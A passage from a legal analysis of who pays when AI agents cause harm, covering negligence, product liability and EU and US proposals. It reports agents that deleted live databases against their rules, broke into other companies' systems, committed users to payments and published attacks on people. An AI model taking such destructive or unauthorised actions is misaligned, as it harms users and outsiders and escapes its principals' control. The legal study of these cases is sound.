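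It is also unclear when a copy of software reaches the market. Each physical item has its own date, so the Directive would cover a kettle that a factory first supplies in 2027 even if its design is from 2020. Courts have yet to decide whether each download also has its own date. Until they do, a claimant should record the dates and version numbers of both the harness and the model, since these could determine which law applies.

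### The four claimants under the Directive

The Directive helps only the hobbyist, and the other three would not necessarily do better if they were individuals instead of companies.

| Claimant | Result for the invented case | Result for an individual in a similar position |
|---|---|---|
| The hobbyist | Up to $900 for recovering the photos | The same |
| The firm | Nothing: it is a company, and the database was for work | A freelancer who lost clients' files gets nothing, because the files were for work |
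| The firm's customer | Nothing: it is a company that lost bookings | A driver whose car rental fell through gets nothing for the lost money |
| The stranger | Nothing: it is a company that paid for an investigation | A neighbour whose private files the agent deleted could claim the cost of recovering them |

The Dutch news article *Wist een software-update je foto's?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026) explains the new law with the example of an app that empties someone's photo library, which is almost exactly the hobbyist's case. The hobbyist's claim is promising if the agent itself erased private photos without being asked, the country has transposed the Directive, and the product or a relevant update reached the market on or after 9 December. It is much less certain if the agent only wrote a script, or if the harness and model both predate that.

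The amount is still small for a lawsuit. An expert's report could cost more than $900, so whether the hobbyist can afford to sue may depend on the presumptions.

The firm, by contrast, may have to pay under the Directive. If it sells software to consumers and a defect destroys their private files, it is a manufacturer and cannot limit its liability to them by contract. To recover its own $60,000 loss, it has to rely on its contracts or on national negligence law, both of which the Directive leaves in place.

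## Negligence, product claims and the user's own share of the blame

In the United States, people can usually sue for negligence if somebody's carelessness harms them, even without a contract. The firm's customer and the stranger may therefore have a claim against companies they never dealt with. But both have lost only money, and American courts seldom award compensation for that alone in negligence cases. The hobbyist and the firm face a different problem, because the company can reply that they were careless too.

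### Duty, breach and causation

California's general rule makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of "ordinary care or skill", except to the extent that the injured person's own carelessness was to blame. The California Senate Rules Committee quotes this rule in *AB 316* (2025), its analysis of a bill on AI. A claimant has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of loss that courts compensate.

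Companies generally owe a duty of care to people whose health or property their products could foreseeably harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot app, a federal judge in Florida let a negligence claim proceed in May 2025. She reasoned that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. The same reasoning fits a tool maker, which controls an agent's harness and default settings. But Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that courts have not yet adopted a general duty for AI companies, so each claimant has to argue that the company owed them one.

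American judges often decide whether a defendant breached its duty by using a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Under this test, a defendant is careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a live database once in 100,000 sessions, at an average loss of $60,000. The expected loss is 60 cents a session. A confirmation prompt might appear in one session in 20 and take five seconds of a programmer's time, which at $60 an hour comes to about 0.4 cents a session. Even if users refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's paid testers did, the prompt would prevent about 8 cents of loss a session, or 20 times its cost. A tool maker that left it out would look careless. But if the agent made this mistake only once in ten million sessions, the prompt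 would cost more than it saved. The firm that lost its database therefore needs the tool maker's figures on how often the agent wrongly deletes data.

A host's failure to delay deletions may be easier to criticise, because a delay is a small burden and works even when nobody reads the prompts. A writer for The Daily WTF, a website about software blunders, is sceptical, saying that most cloud hosts let anyone with the right key delete things through an API without confirmation. A court would consider that practice but would not have to accept it as careful. In 1932 Hand held the owners of two tugs responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug owners supplied them.

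The firm also has to show that the loss would probably not have happened without the breach. Several companies can each have caused the same deletion under this test. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe a two-week experiment in *Agents of Chaos* in which an agent disabled its owner's email system because somebody else had asked it to keep a secret. They ask whether the fault lay with that person, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the harness or the company that trained the model. A negligence claimant can sue everyone whose carelessness contributed to the loss.

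Rerunning the session can help prove causation. If the agent made the deletion in 12 of 100 reruns under the original conditions, but in only 1 of 100 when also told to ask first, the instruction would have prevented about 11 of every 12 deletions. That makes it about 92% likely that the missing instruction caused the deletion in the user's session, above the 50% that a civil claimant has to exceed. Courts have used similar arithmetic in cases about whether a drug caused an illness.

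Finally, the harm has to be foreseeable. The claimant normally needs to show only that this general kind of harm was predictable, not that the tool maker could have predicted that its agent would delete volume 71 on a particular afternoon. After the July break-ins, the law professor Ryan Calo said that proving this "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen", according to Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026). Each published deletion also makes it harder for a tool maker to argue that the next one was unforeseeable.

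In a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that the harm was not foreseeable because it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would hardly help a tool maker whose agent deleted a database, because no criminal came between the product and the harm.

### Lost money and deleted data

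The economic loss rule bars many negligence claims for pure economic loss, or lost money alone. One reason is that a single mistake can cost an almost unlimited number of people money. In 2019, for example, the California Supreme Court refused compensation to businesses that had lost customers but suffered no property damage when a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes.

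The firm's customer is in much the same position. It lost $8,000 in bookings because an agent damaged somebody else's database. California makes an exception for some claimants with a "special relationship" to the defendant. In 1979 the same court let an airport restaurant sue a building contractor for business lost through delays, although the airport's owner had hired the contractor. The contractor was working on the restaurant's premises and could see that a delay would hurt the restaurant. A tool maker has probably never heard of the firm's customer, so the exception is unlikely to apply.

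Courts also use the economic loss rule to stop people from getting around their contracts by suing for negligence. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), the California Supreme Court rejected a borrower's claim that his bank had negligently handled his request to change his loan, because the claim arose from the loan contract. A tool maker would argue that the firm's claim for lost business likewise arises from their contract.

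The firm may therefore have no negligence claim unless a deleted database counts as damaged property. If it does, the firm can claim the $20,000 it spent on restoration and probably the $40,000 of business it lost as a result.

American courts have not settled whether losing data counts as property damage. Many of the most relevant decisions concern insurance policies. In 2000 a federal court in Arizona held that a power cut that wiped settings from a company's computers had caused "physical damage". Three years later, a California appeal court held that a company that lost its database through an operator's mistake had suffered no "direct physical loss". In 2007 New York's highest court ruled that a person can sue over the wrongful taking of electronic records, much as with paper ones, but such a claim requires an intentional act.

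The better view is that deleting a database damages property. A fire that destroyed the same records on paper would plainly damage property, and the owner's loss is identical. The hobbyist can also argue that the agent altered a disk the hobbyist owns. The firm can't make this argument because its database was on the host's disk.

| Claimant | Negligence claim in the US | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
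| The hobbyist | $900, as damage to the contents of their own computer | The contract's exclusions, and proving carelessness for so small a sum |
| The firm | $60,000 if data is property | If it is not, the economic loss rule |
| The firm's customer | $8,000, probably unsuccessful | Pure economic loss; its contract with the firm is a better basis |
| The stranger | $15,000, probably unsuccessful | The agent damaged nothing, so this too is pure economic loss |

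The stranger may do better under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets victims of unauthorised access sue if they have lost at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of investigating. But the defendant must have gained access intentionally. The stranger could probably prove that against someone who told an agent to probe its systems, but would struggle to if the agent had gone there on its own while doing a different job.

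### Can a company blame the agent?

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from avoiding liability by pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If a firm's customer sued the model developer, the tool maker and the firm itself, all three could lose this defence.

The law removes fewer defenses than its supporters' arguments might suggest. Business groups objected that an early version could have stopped defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. Legislators then added a clause, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, that lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A tool maker cannot argue that it owes nothing because the agent chose to delete the database. But the claimant still has to prove negligence, and the tool maker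 can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, or that the firm caused it by leaving a powerful key on a disk.

The California Senate Rules Committee found no defendant that had used the autonomy defence successfully. Its example of a failed attempt is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case from British Columbia. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy required him to apply before the flight, and the airline refused him the discount. A tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

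Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, a form of negligence that covers careless false statements. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), he had to prove that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue and careless, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada replied that he could have found the right policy elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It also said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission".

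The decision is weaker authority than its fame suggests. It does not bind American courts, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked and apparently did not rely on any disclaimer. McCarthy Tétrault suggests that the airline might have defended itself by showing how it had trained and tested the system. A tool maker with good test records would try that defence. But the basic principle is old and widely accepted. In 1972, for example, an American appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had renewed by mistake.

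Negligent misrepresentation could also help users get past the economic loss rule, because American courts often allow claims for lost money alone when somebody relied on carelessly supplied business information. If a tool maker wrongly stated that its agent always asks before deleting data, and a firm connected the agent to its database because of that statement, the firm might recover its loss without having to show that data is property. The tool maker would point to its warnings and argue that the firm should not have relied on one sentence. The firm would therefore have the strongest claim if the tool maker made a specific statement and gave only general warnings.

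### When American courts treat software as a product

Under American product liability law, a manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defective product, so the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. The rules cover products but not services, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to apply them to software. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, an influential summary of American law defines a product as tangible property but can also include other things that people distribute and use in a similar way.

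*Garcia* is the best-known case to apply these rules to a language model. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of conversations with its chatbots. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that the judge treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of age checks. The judge also allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component to proceed, which could matter to a developer whose model runs inside another company's agent.

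The case settled before the court decided whether the app was defective. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early victories like this one might offer "false hope". Later rulings on other software have been mixed.

| Software | Ruling or current position |
|---|---|
| Social media platforms, *K.G.M. v. Meta* (California) | Services, so the product claims failed, but a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 |
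| Social media features, federal cases in California | Some features can count as products |
| Snapchat, *Neville v. Snap* (California) | The judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the claims proceed |
| The Uber app | Two California courts treated it as part of a service; a federal court applying California law treated it as a product |
| ChatGPT | Undecided in a group of cases that a San Francisco court began coordinating in February 2026 |

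OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in the San Francisco cases, as National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports. In the Florida State lawsuits, it has argued that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

A coding agent should be easier than a chatbot to classify as a product. Character Technologies could argue that its app harmed a user through words, but a command that deletes a folder communicates no idea to anyone. The judge in *K.G.M.* objected that people use social media in too many different ways for a court to judge its design by one standard. That objection is weak against a coding agent's harness, which is the same for every user.

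Winning this argument would be especially useful in California, where one test for defective design weighs the design's benefits against its risks. Under that test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the harm, the manufacturer has to justify the design. The hobbyist would then not need the tool maker's figures to prove carelessness. But strict liability does not normally cover pure economic loss either, so the firm would still have to show that its database was property, and the firm's customer would still be unlikely to recover its lost bookings.

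### The argument that users should bear the loss

After Jer Crane blamed Cursor and Railway for the PocketOS deletion, many people online blamed him. Baba Aissa (2026) took a headline from that reaction, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"). The case against the user has four parts, which vary a lot in strength: the user chose the agent, gave it access, had been warned and could have kept backups.

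The first is the weakest. Users don't usually accept a product's defects by choosing it, and a defendant who says that a user assumed a risk has to show that the user knew about it. The Daily WTF argues that Crane knew or should have known, because he had listed earlier disasters involving Cursor. The writer says this made it "even more foolish" to let the agent work without close supervision. But if those incidents were public enough for a small car rental software company to know about them, Cursor's maker had even more reason to know about them and improve its safeguards.

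Blame for the agent's access is harder to assign. PocketOS was careless to leave the key where the agent could read it, but that is different from telling the agent to use it. Crane complains that Railway gave "no warning" that a key created to manage web domains could do anything else. The Daily WTF's writer tried creating a project key and partly agreed. Railway never offered a choice of permissions, and even the narrowest type of key could do anything within one environment. A customer who wanted a script to change web addresses therefore had to give it a key that could also delete the database.

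In the writer's view, this made it even more important to keep the key safe. Crane had already said that PocketOS "would never have stored it" had it known what the key could do. His lack of knowledge could matter in court, because people are generally responsible only for the kinds of harm that made their conduct careless. Leaving a domain key in a file risks letting somebody redirect a company's web traffic. If Crane reasonably believed that the key could do nothing more, the deletion was outside the risk he took, but if he should have checked, he shares the blame for it.

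The warnings help the companies only somewhat. Railway's documentation did state that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Crane complained that this was "buried", but a customer who relies on backups should read the page about them. General warnings that agents make mistakes are less persuasive, because American courts do not usually let a manufacturer use a warning in place of a reasonable safety feature.

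PocketOS had given the agent safety rules, and the agent broke them. The agent's "confession" is poor evidence of why it broke them, but The Daily WTF points out that the agent could list the rules because they were in the text it was working from. If the log confirms this, PocketOS can argue that it took a sensible precaution and that the product did not follow the rules. Cursor's defenders can answer that everyone knows language models sometimes fail to follow instructions, so users also need limits that a model cannot override.

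The Daily WTF also blames PocketOS, perhaps unfairly, for switching off Cursor's protections. The writer describes approval rules for tools that connect Cursor to outside services, but the agent deleted the volume with an ordinary terminal command. Crane has not disclosed which approval setting he used for terminal commands. A court would need the log before holding his settings against him.

The lack of a recent backup is the strongest point against the user. Keeping a recent copy with a second company is cheap, and it is common advice whether or not an agent is involved. PocketOS had a three-month-old copy outside the lost volume, so it evidently knew how to make one. Still, the lack of a recent backup made the consequences of the deletion worse but did not cause it. Not wearing a seat belt similarly worsens the injuries from a car crash, and American states disagree about whether an unbelted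 passenger should receive less compensation.

### Failures of planning

*Acting with AI* (Yao, June 2026) proposes a more systematic way to divide the blame, using the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act together. In a shared activity, each person's plan has to fit with the other's, both have to adjust as things change, and both have to know what they are doing together. Users often behave as if an AI agent shared a plan with them, although Yao does not argue that it truly can. Harm occurs when the apparent shared plan breaks down.

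The framework distinguishes three kinds of interaction. In the first, a person controls the software step by step, as with a calculator, and ordinary product rules apply. In the second, the person and the agent collaborate. Either the person sets the goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, or the agent gives advice that the person carries out. In the third, the agent drifts, replacing the user's goal with one that nobody approved. Yao tests the framework on four cases based on real events.

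| Case | What failed | Who should bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. It agreed to a sponsorship costing about $31,000 | His plan never included the payment | The companies behind the agent, if it could commit him without a spending limit or confirmation; he shares the fault if he knowingly let it make such deals |
| In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed court decisions that ChatGPT had invented | The lawyers did not know where the text came from or how reliable it was | The developer if the interface hid the uncertainty; the lawyers if they ignored clear warnings |
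| A companion chatbot drifted into encouraging self-harm | No shared plan remained | The developer, under strict liability |
| A coding agent published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its work | It departed from its operator's purpose and published without review | Possibly the developer first; the operator's share depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave it |

A court would classify a harmful action by answering four questions from the agent's log. Did a person set a goal? Do the agent's recorded steps connect that goal to the harmful action? Was the action within the agent's permissions? Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible?

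In the firm's case, a developer set the goal of repairing a login. The log loosely links the deletion to that goal, because the agent mistook the volume for a leftover test copy. The key technically allowed the deletion, but nobody had given it to the agent for that purpose or confirmed the command. Under the framework, the deletion would therefore count as an unauthorised way of pursuing an authorised goal, rather than as drift.

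For such cases Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. A client who chooses the result but not the method is generally not liable for a contractor's carelessness, so responsibility should fall on the companies that built or supplied the agent. The comparison is awkward here because the contractor rule mainly protects clients when outsiders sue them, whereas the firm is itself the victim. It also oddly implies that a user who gives a vague instruction and goes home has less control over the agent, and so less responsibility, than one who supervises it closely.

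Yao partly deals with this by increasing the user's share of the fault if the user knowingly chose an autonomous mode and the choice was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. Many coding agents now use automated review by default, and a user who left that setting alone has hardly made an informed choice to let the agent delete a live database.

The paper's proposed standard of care for developers is easier to apply. It would require an agent to get confirmation before high-risk actions, disclose how reliable its advice is, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. A court could check for these features without studying the model itself, and could hold missing records against a company that controlled the logging. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against actual judgments. The framework also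 addresses who should be responsible, not which losses courts will compensate, so the firm would still face the economic loss rule.

### Dividing the loss

When both sides are at fault, most American courts divide the loss in proportion to their fault, though the result depends heavily on the state. If a jury finds the firm 40% to blame for its $60,000 loss, the firm recovers 60% of it, or $36,000, before any cap.

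| Rule | Firm 40% to blame | Firm 60% to blame |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant's share reduces the award (California, New York) | $36,000 | $24,000 |
| The same, but a claimant who is mostly to blame gets nothing (most states) | $36,000 | $0 |
| Any fault generally bars the claim (Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia) | $0 | $0 |

Juries have no formula for choosing the percentage, but they can reach a fairer figure by considering the deletion and the missing backup separately. Suppose a recent backup would have limited the firm's loss to $15,000. A jury might hold the firm responsible for 20% of that sum because of the key, and for half of the other $45,000 because it had no recent backup. The firm would then recover $12,000 plus $22,500, or $34,500, and its overall share of the blame would be 42.5%. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, recommends dividing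 a loss this way when its parts have different causes.

The companies may also have to share the remaining 60%. If the jury put 35% of the blame on the tool maker and 25% on the host, their shares would be $21,000 and $15,000. In California, the firm could collect the whole $36,000 from either company, and that company could then seek a contribution from the other. In many other states, each company would owe only its own share, so the firm would lose $15,000 if the host went bankrupt.

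A contractual cap can make the firm's share of the blame largely irrelevant to what it recovers. Under a $2,400 cap that covers negligence, the firm would recover $2,400 from the tool maker whether the firm was 10% or 90% to blame. Its own fault would reduce the payment only above 96%. The firm therefore has little reason to spend money arguing about its percentage unless it can defeat the cap, for example by proving gross negligence, or sue a host whose contract has a higher cap.

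## Proposals for new liability rules

Under existing law, the firm may recover only a small part of its $60,000 loss, and its customer and the stranger may recover nothing. Since 2022, legislators and campaigners in Europe and the United States have proposed new rules. Some would make carelessness easier to prove, and others would remove the need to prove it. But several would not help the firm, because they apply only to catastrophes or to harm to outsiders.

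### The EU's withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022, on the same day as the new Product Liability Directive. It would have helped claimants prove their case under their own country's fault rules, the European counterparts of negligence law. It would not have created a new right to compensation.

Part of that help was a disclosure duty for high-risk systems. A claimant could first ask the company for evidence about the system. If the company refused and the claim was plausible, a court could order disclosure, even before the claimant had sued. The court could also order the company to preserve evidence. If the company disobeyed, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care, unless the company proved otherwise. Early disclosure would have given claimants a better chance of getting a log before the software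 deleted it than they have under the Product Liability Directive.

The other part was a presumption of causation. The firm's claim has two causal steps, since the tool maker's carelessness has to affect what the agent does, and the agent's action then has to cause the loss. A court could have presumed the first step if three conditions held:

1. The tool maker had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, for example by not requiring confirmation before a deletion.
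2. The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the agent did.
3. The firm had proved that the agent's action caused the loss.

The tool maker could have rebutted the presumption, for instance by showing that the agent deleted the volume just as often in reruns with the missing safeguard added.

An ordinary coding agent is not high-risk, so the firm would have had no right to disclosure. It could have used the presumption only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. A firm with a full log might have failed to qualify because the log made causation easier to prove. People harmed by high-risk systems, such as a job applicant whom a hiring tool had unlawfully rejected, had the most to gain.

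The directive would have covered companies and work data, which the Product Liability Directive leaves out. But national law would still have decided which losses counted. German fault rules generally exclude pure economic loss, while French rules often allow it, so a booking customer might have recovered the $8,000 in France but not in Germany.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive. The Product Liability Directive, which has its own disclosure rules and presumptions, had also taken over part of the proposal's purpose.

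### The debate on bringing it back

The European Parliament debated the withdrawn rules on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes. She said people call such a charger "cheap, dangerous junk" and its manufacturer has to pay. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI.

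Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. The centre-right holds that Europe needs less regulation, but its members do not all agree. According to Jahangir's interview with Risto Uuk, Axel Voss, a German centre-right member who had been in charge of the liability directive in Parliament, is among those who see gaps in the law.

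The AI Act gives harmed people no general right to compensation, so it cannot replace a liability law. But from 9 December, a European whose private files an agent destroys can sue the agent's manufacturer, much as the owner of a house burnt by a charger can sue the charger's manufacturer. This weakens van Sparrentak's charger comparison. The remaining gaps are work data, pure economic loss and prototypes that a company never sells. Reviving the 2022 text would only partly fill them, because it would not have changed which losses national law compensates. The Commission had not proposed a replacement by early December.

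### Product liability: the AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems, so claimants would no longer have to argue state by state that software is a product.

Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* lists four grounds for suing a developer: a defective design, a failure to warn, a broken express promise, and a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous when the developer deployed it. To prove a defective design, the claimant normally has to show that the developer could reasonably have chosen a safer one. The bill's text, as reproduced on congress.wiki, drops that requirement if the design is "manifestly unreasonable".

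The bill would also let a court infer a defect from the circumstances if the harm was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely the result of other causes. The word "solely" would help the firm, whose stray key and missing backup contributed to the loss. The tool maker could hardly argue that these were the only causes when the agent had deleted a volume nobody had mentioned.

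The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury, so the firm might be able to recover without proving that its database was property. The definition might also help the firm's customer. A similar but wider Senate proposal covers financial harm too, and would bar courts from enforcing contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. A cap that leaves the firm with 4% of its loss would be an obvious one to challenge, but sellers could still argue that moderate caps are reasonable.

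The AI LEAD Act would apply to any case filed after its enactment, even if the harm happened earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. A firm that lost its data in 2026 might therefore still benefit from a law passed in 2027. Congress has not passed the bill, which lapses when the current Congress ends in early January. Supporters will then have to reintroduce it with a new lead sponsor, because Durbin is retiring from the Senate.

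### Liability to outsiders: the SAFE AI Act and similar ideas

The draft SAFE AI Act would mainly regulate the developers of the most capable models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. They call this liability regime "ambitious".

This kind of rule would fit the stranger's case well. It would cover an intrusion by an agent that went off course while doing an ordinary job, which the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act handles poorly because it requires intent. But the rule's wording could exclude many people. The hobbyist and the firm chose to use the agent, so they are probably not third parties. The firm's customer did not choose it, and the agent deleted some of the customer's own records. But a developer could argue that the agent acted against the firm's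 database and harmed the customer only indirectly.

Liability also depends on whose intention counts. When a Railway engineer tested agents on a competitor's network, he presumably meant them to probe it. If "unintended" means contrary to the user's instructions, the competitor would have a claim against the engineer or his employer but not against the model developer.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, the text of a discussion draft on 2 December. They have not introduced it as a bill, and Maloy is its only Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could adopt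 stronger rules.

Representative Lori Trahan had already released a separate draft, the CLAIM Act, on 7 October. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm that their agents cause. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models.

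After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a narrower liability framework, limited to developers of models capable of autonomous cyberattacks. This comes from Stanciuc's summary of a Politico report, and the summary leaves out the most important details, including whether a company would have to pay even if it had been careful. The framework could help the stranger, but not a person whose photos an agent deleted, because deleting a folder on the user's own computer is not a cyberattack.

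### Strict liability for catastrophes: the ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute has written a model bill for American states, Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. It would declare frontier AI development an abnormally dangerous activity and make developers strictly liable for catastrophes that their models cause. A catastrophe means at least one of the following:

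- the deaths of 100 or more people;
- serious injury or illness in 500 or more;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage over 12 months.

Only frontier developers would be liable, meaning companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations and control a model capable of such harm. A developer whose largest run was below that threshold would not be liable, even if its model were equally dangerous. Tool makers, hosts and users would be exempt unless they were affiliated with the developer. If one developer had built its model on another's, a victim could recover full damages from either, and the two could divide the cost afterwards.

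A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously. It also could not rely on liability caps or arbitration clauses, or make its customers pay its damages. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering the injury.

Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model, and the developer can no longer withdraw it. For five years after the release, the ARCH Act would make the developer liable for catastrophes caused by any copy or modified version. This is stricter than the Act's rule for other models, but it is also more lenient because it covers only catastrophes that were reasonably foreseeable.

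None of the four claimants comes close to the thresholds. The firm's $60,000 loss is 0.006% of $1 billion. Losses over a year are added together for the property threshold, so many small deletions could in theory reach it, but 16,667 firms would have to lose $60,000 each. If only the $20,000 spent restoring each database counts as property damage, it would take more than 50,000 firms. The first firms to lose data could not know whether enough others would follow.

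This model bill has no legal force until a legislature adopts it, and no state appears to have done so. A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would do more for smaller claimants by designating frontier models as products under a state's existing product liability law and treating their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. The firm would still have to show that its deleted data counts as property.

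### A conditional shield: Illinois SB 3444

Illinois SB 3444 would protect a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) gives the thresholds for a critical harm: death or serious injury to at least 100 people, $1 billion in property damage, or the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The bill covers models trained with more than $100 million of computing.

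In April 2026 OpenAI supported the bill because it focused on the most serious risks while keeping the technology available. OpenAI also warned against a "patchwork" of state rules. The bill would stop applying if Congress passed an overlapping law. A company might well publish more about its safety work in return for legal protection.

However, the bill protects companies that are merely careless, and only when the harm is enormous. A careless developer could be liable for $900 million of property damage but not for $1 billion. Developers therefore have the least financial reason to prevent the worst outcomes, although the reporting condition and the exclusion of recklessness reduce this effect. The bill does not change anything for the four claimants.

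Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois passed a frontier safety bill in 2026. That does not establish that the shield became law, and a developer would be unwise to rely on it without checking the state's statutes.

### Gabriel Weil's argument for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil has made the best-known argument for strict liability. As Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, summarises it, frontier AI development belongs in the same legal class as keeping wild animals, whose owners pay for injuries however careful they were. The argument can be broken into six premises:

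1. A company that builds an advanced AI system exposes people to risks they never accepted.
2. The company will take enough care only if it expects to pay for the harm.
3. Negligence law leaves much of the harm unpaid, because serious risk remains even after every precaution that a court would call reasonable.
4. Strict liability already applies to abnormally dangerous activities, and frontier AI development has the features that justify it.
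5. Some disasters would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for, so the threat of compensation afterwards cannot fully deter them.
6. Courts should therefore make a developer pay extra when a smaller incident reveals that it was running such a risk.

The first premise is most convincing for the stranger, who had no say in whether anyone ran the agent. The firm did choose the agent and could have weighed its price against its risks, although it knew little about the risks and could not change the contract.

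The third premise is the most important for ordinary losses. In the example of the agent whose wrongful deletions cost an average of 60 cents a session, a confirmation prompt prevents about 8 cents of that loss. Once the tool maker adds the prompt, a court may find that it took reasonable care, which would leave users to bear the remaining 52 cents. Under strict liability the tool maker would pay the 52 cents, so it would have a reason to look for safeguards that courts don't know about, or to keep the agent away from live databases until it found one.

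In Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), the business law professor Deven Desai traces strict liability to an 1868 English decision, which held that someone who keeps a thing "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must pay for the natural consequences of its escape. An AI agent getting out of a sandbox resembles such an escape. But strict liability does not cover activities in common use, and coding agents are now common. Desai thinks lawyers could still make a strong case for applying it to experimental systems that most people cannot use.

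The other obstacle is that courts have traditionally identified abnormally dangerous activities, such as using dynamite, by their risk of physical harm, not of financial loss or stolen data. Porcaro (2026) concedes this in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, while supporting strict liability. A judge might extend the rule to these harms, but a legislature could do so more reliably.

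Weil develops the last two premises in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*. Suppose an agent's break-in costs the stranger $15,000, and one in every 10,000 such break-ins would cause a $10 billion disaster. If the developer could pay at most $1 billion, $9 billion of each disaster would go unpaid, which averages $900,000 per break-in. A court following Weil would add that $900,000 to the stranger's $15,000, so that the developer pays for the risk before a disaster it couldn't fully pay for.

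The weakness is that nobody knows whether the one-in-10,000 figure is right, and a tenfold error would change the award from $900,000 to $90,000 or $9 million. Still, the reasoning exposes a problem with the ARCH Act, which applies only after a catastrophe. If the disaster bankrupts the developer, strict liability will come too late for many of the victims. With lawsuits over smaller incidents, companies would face claims earlier.

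### The case for keeping fault

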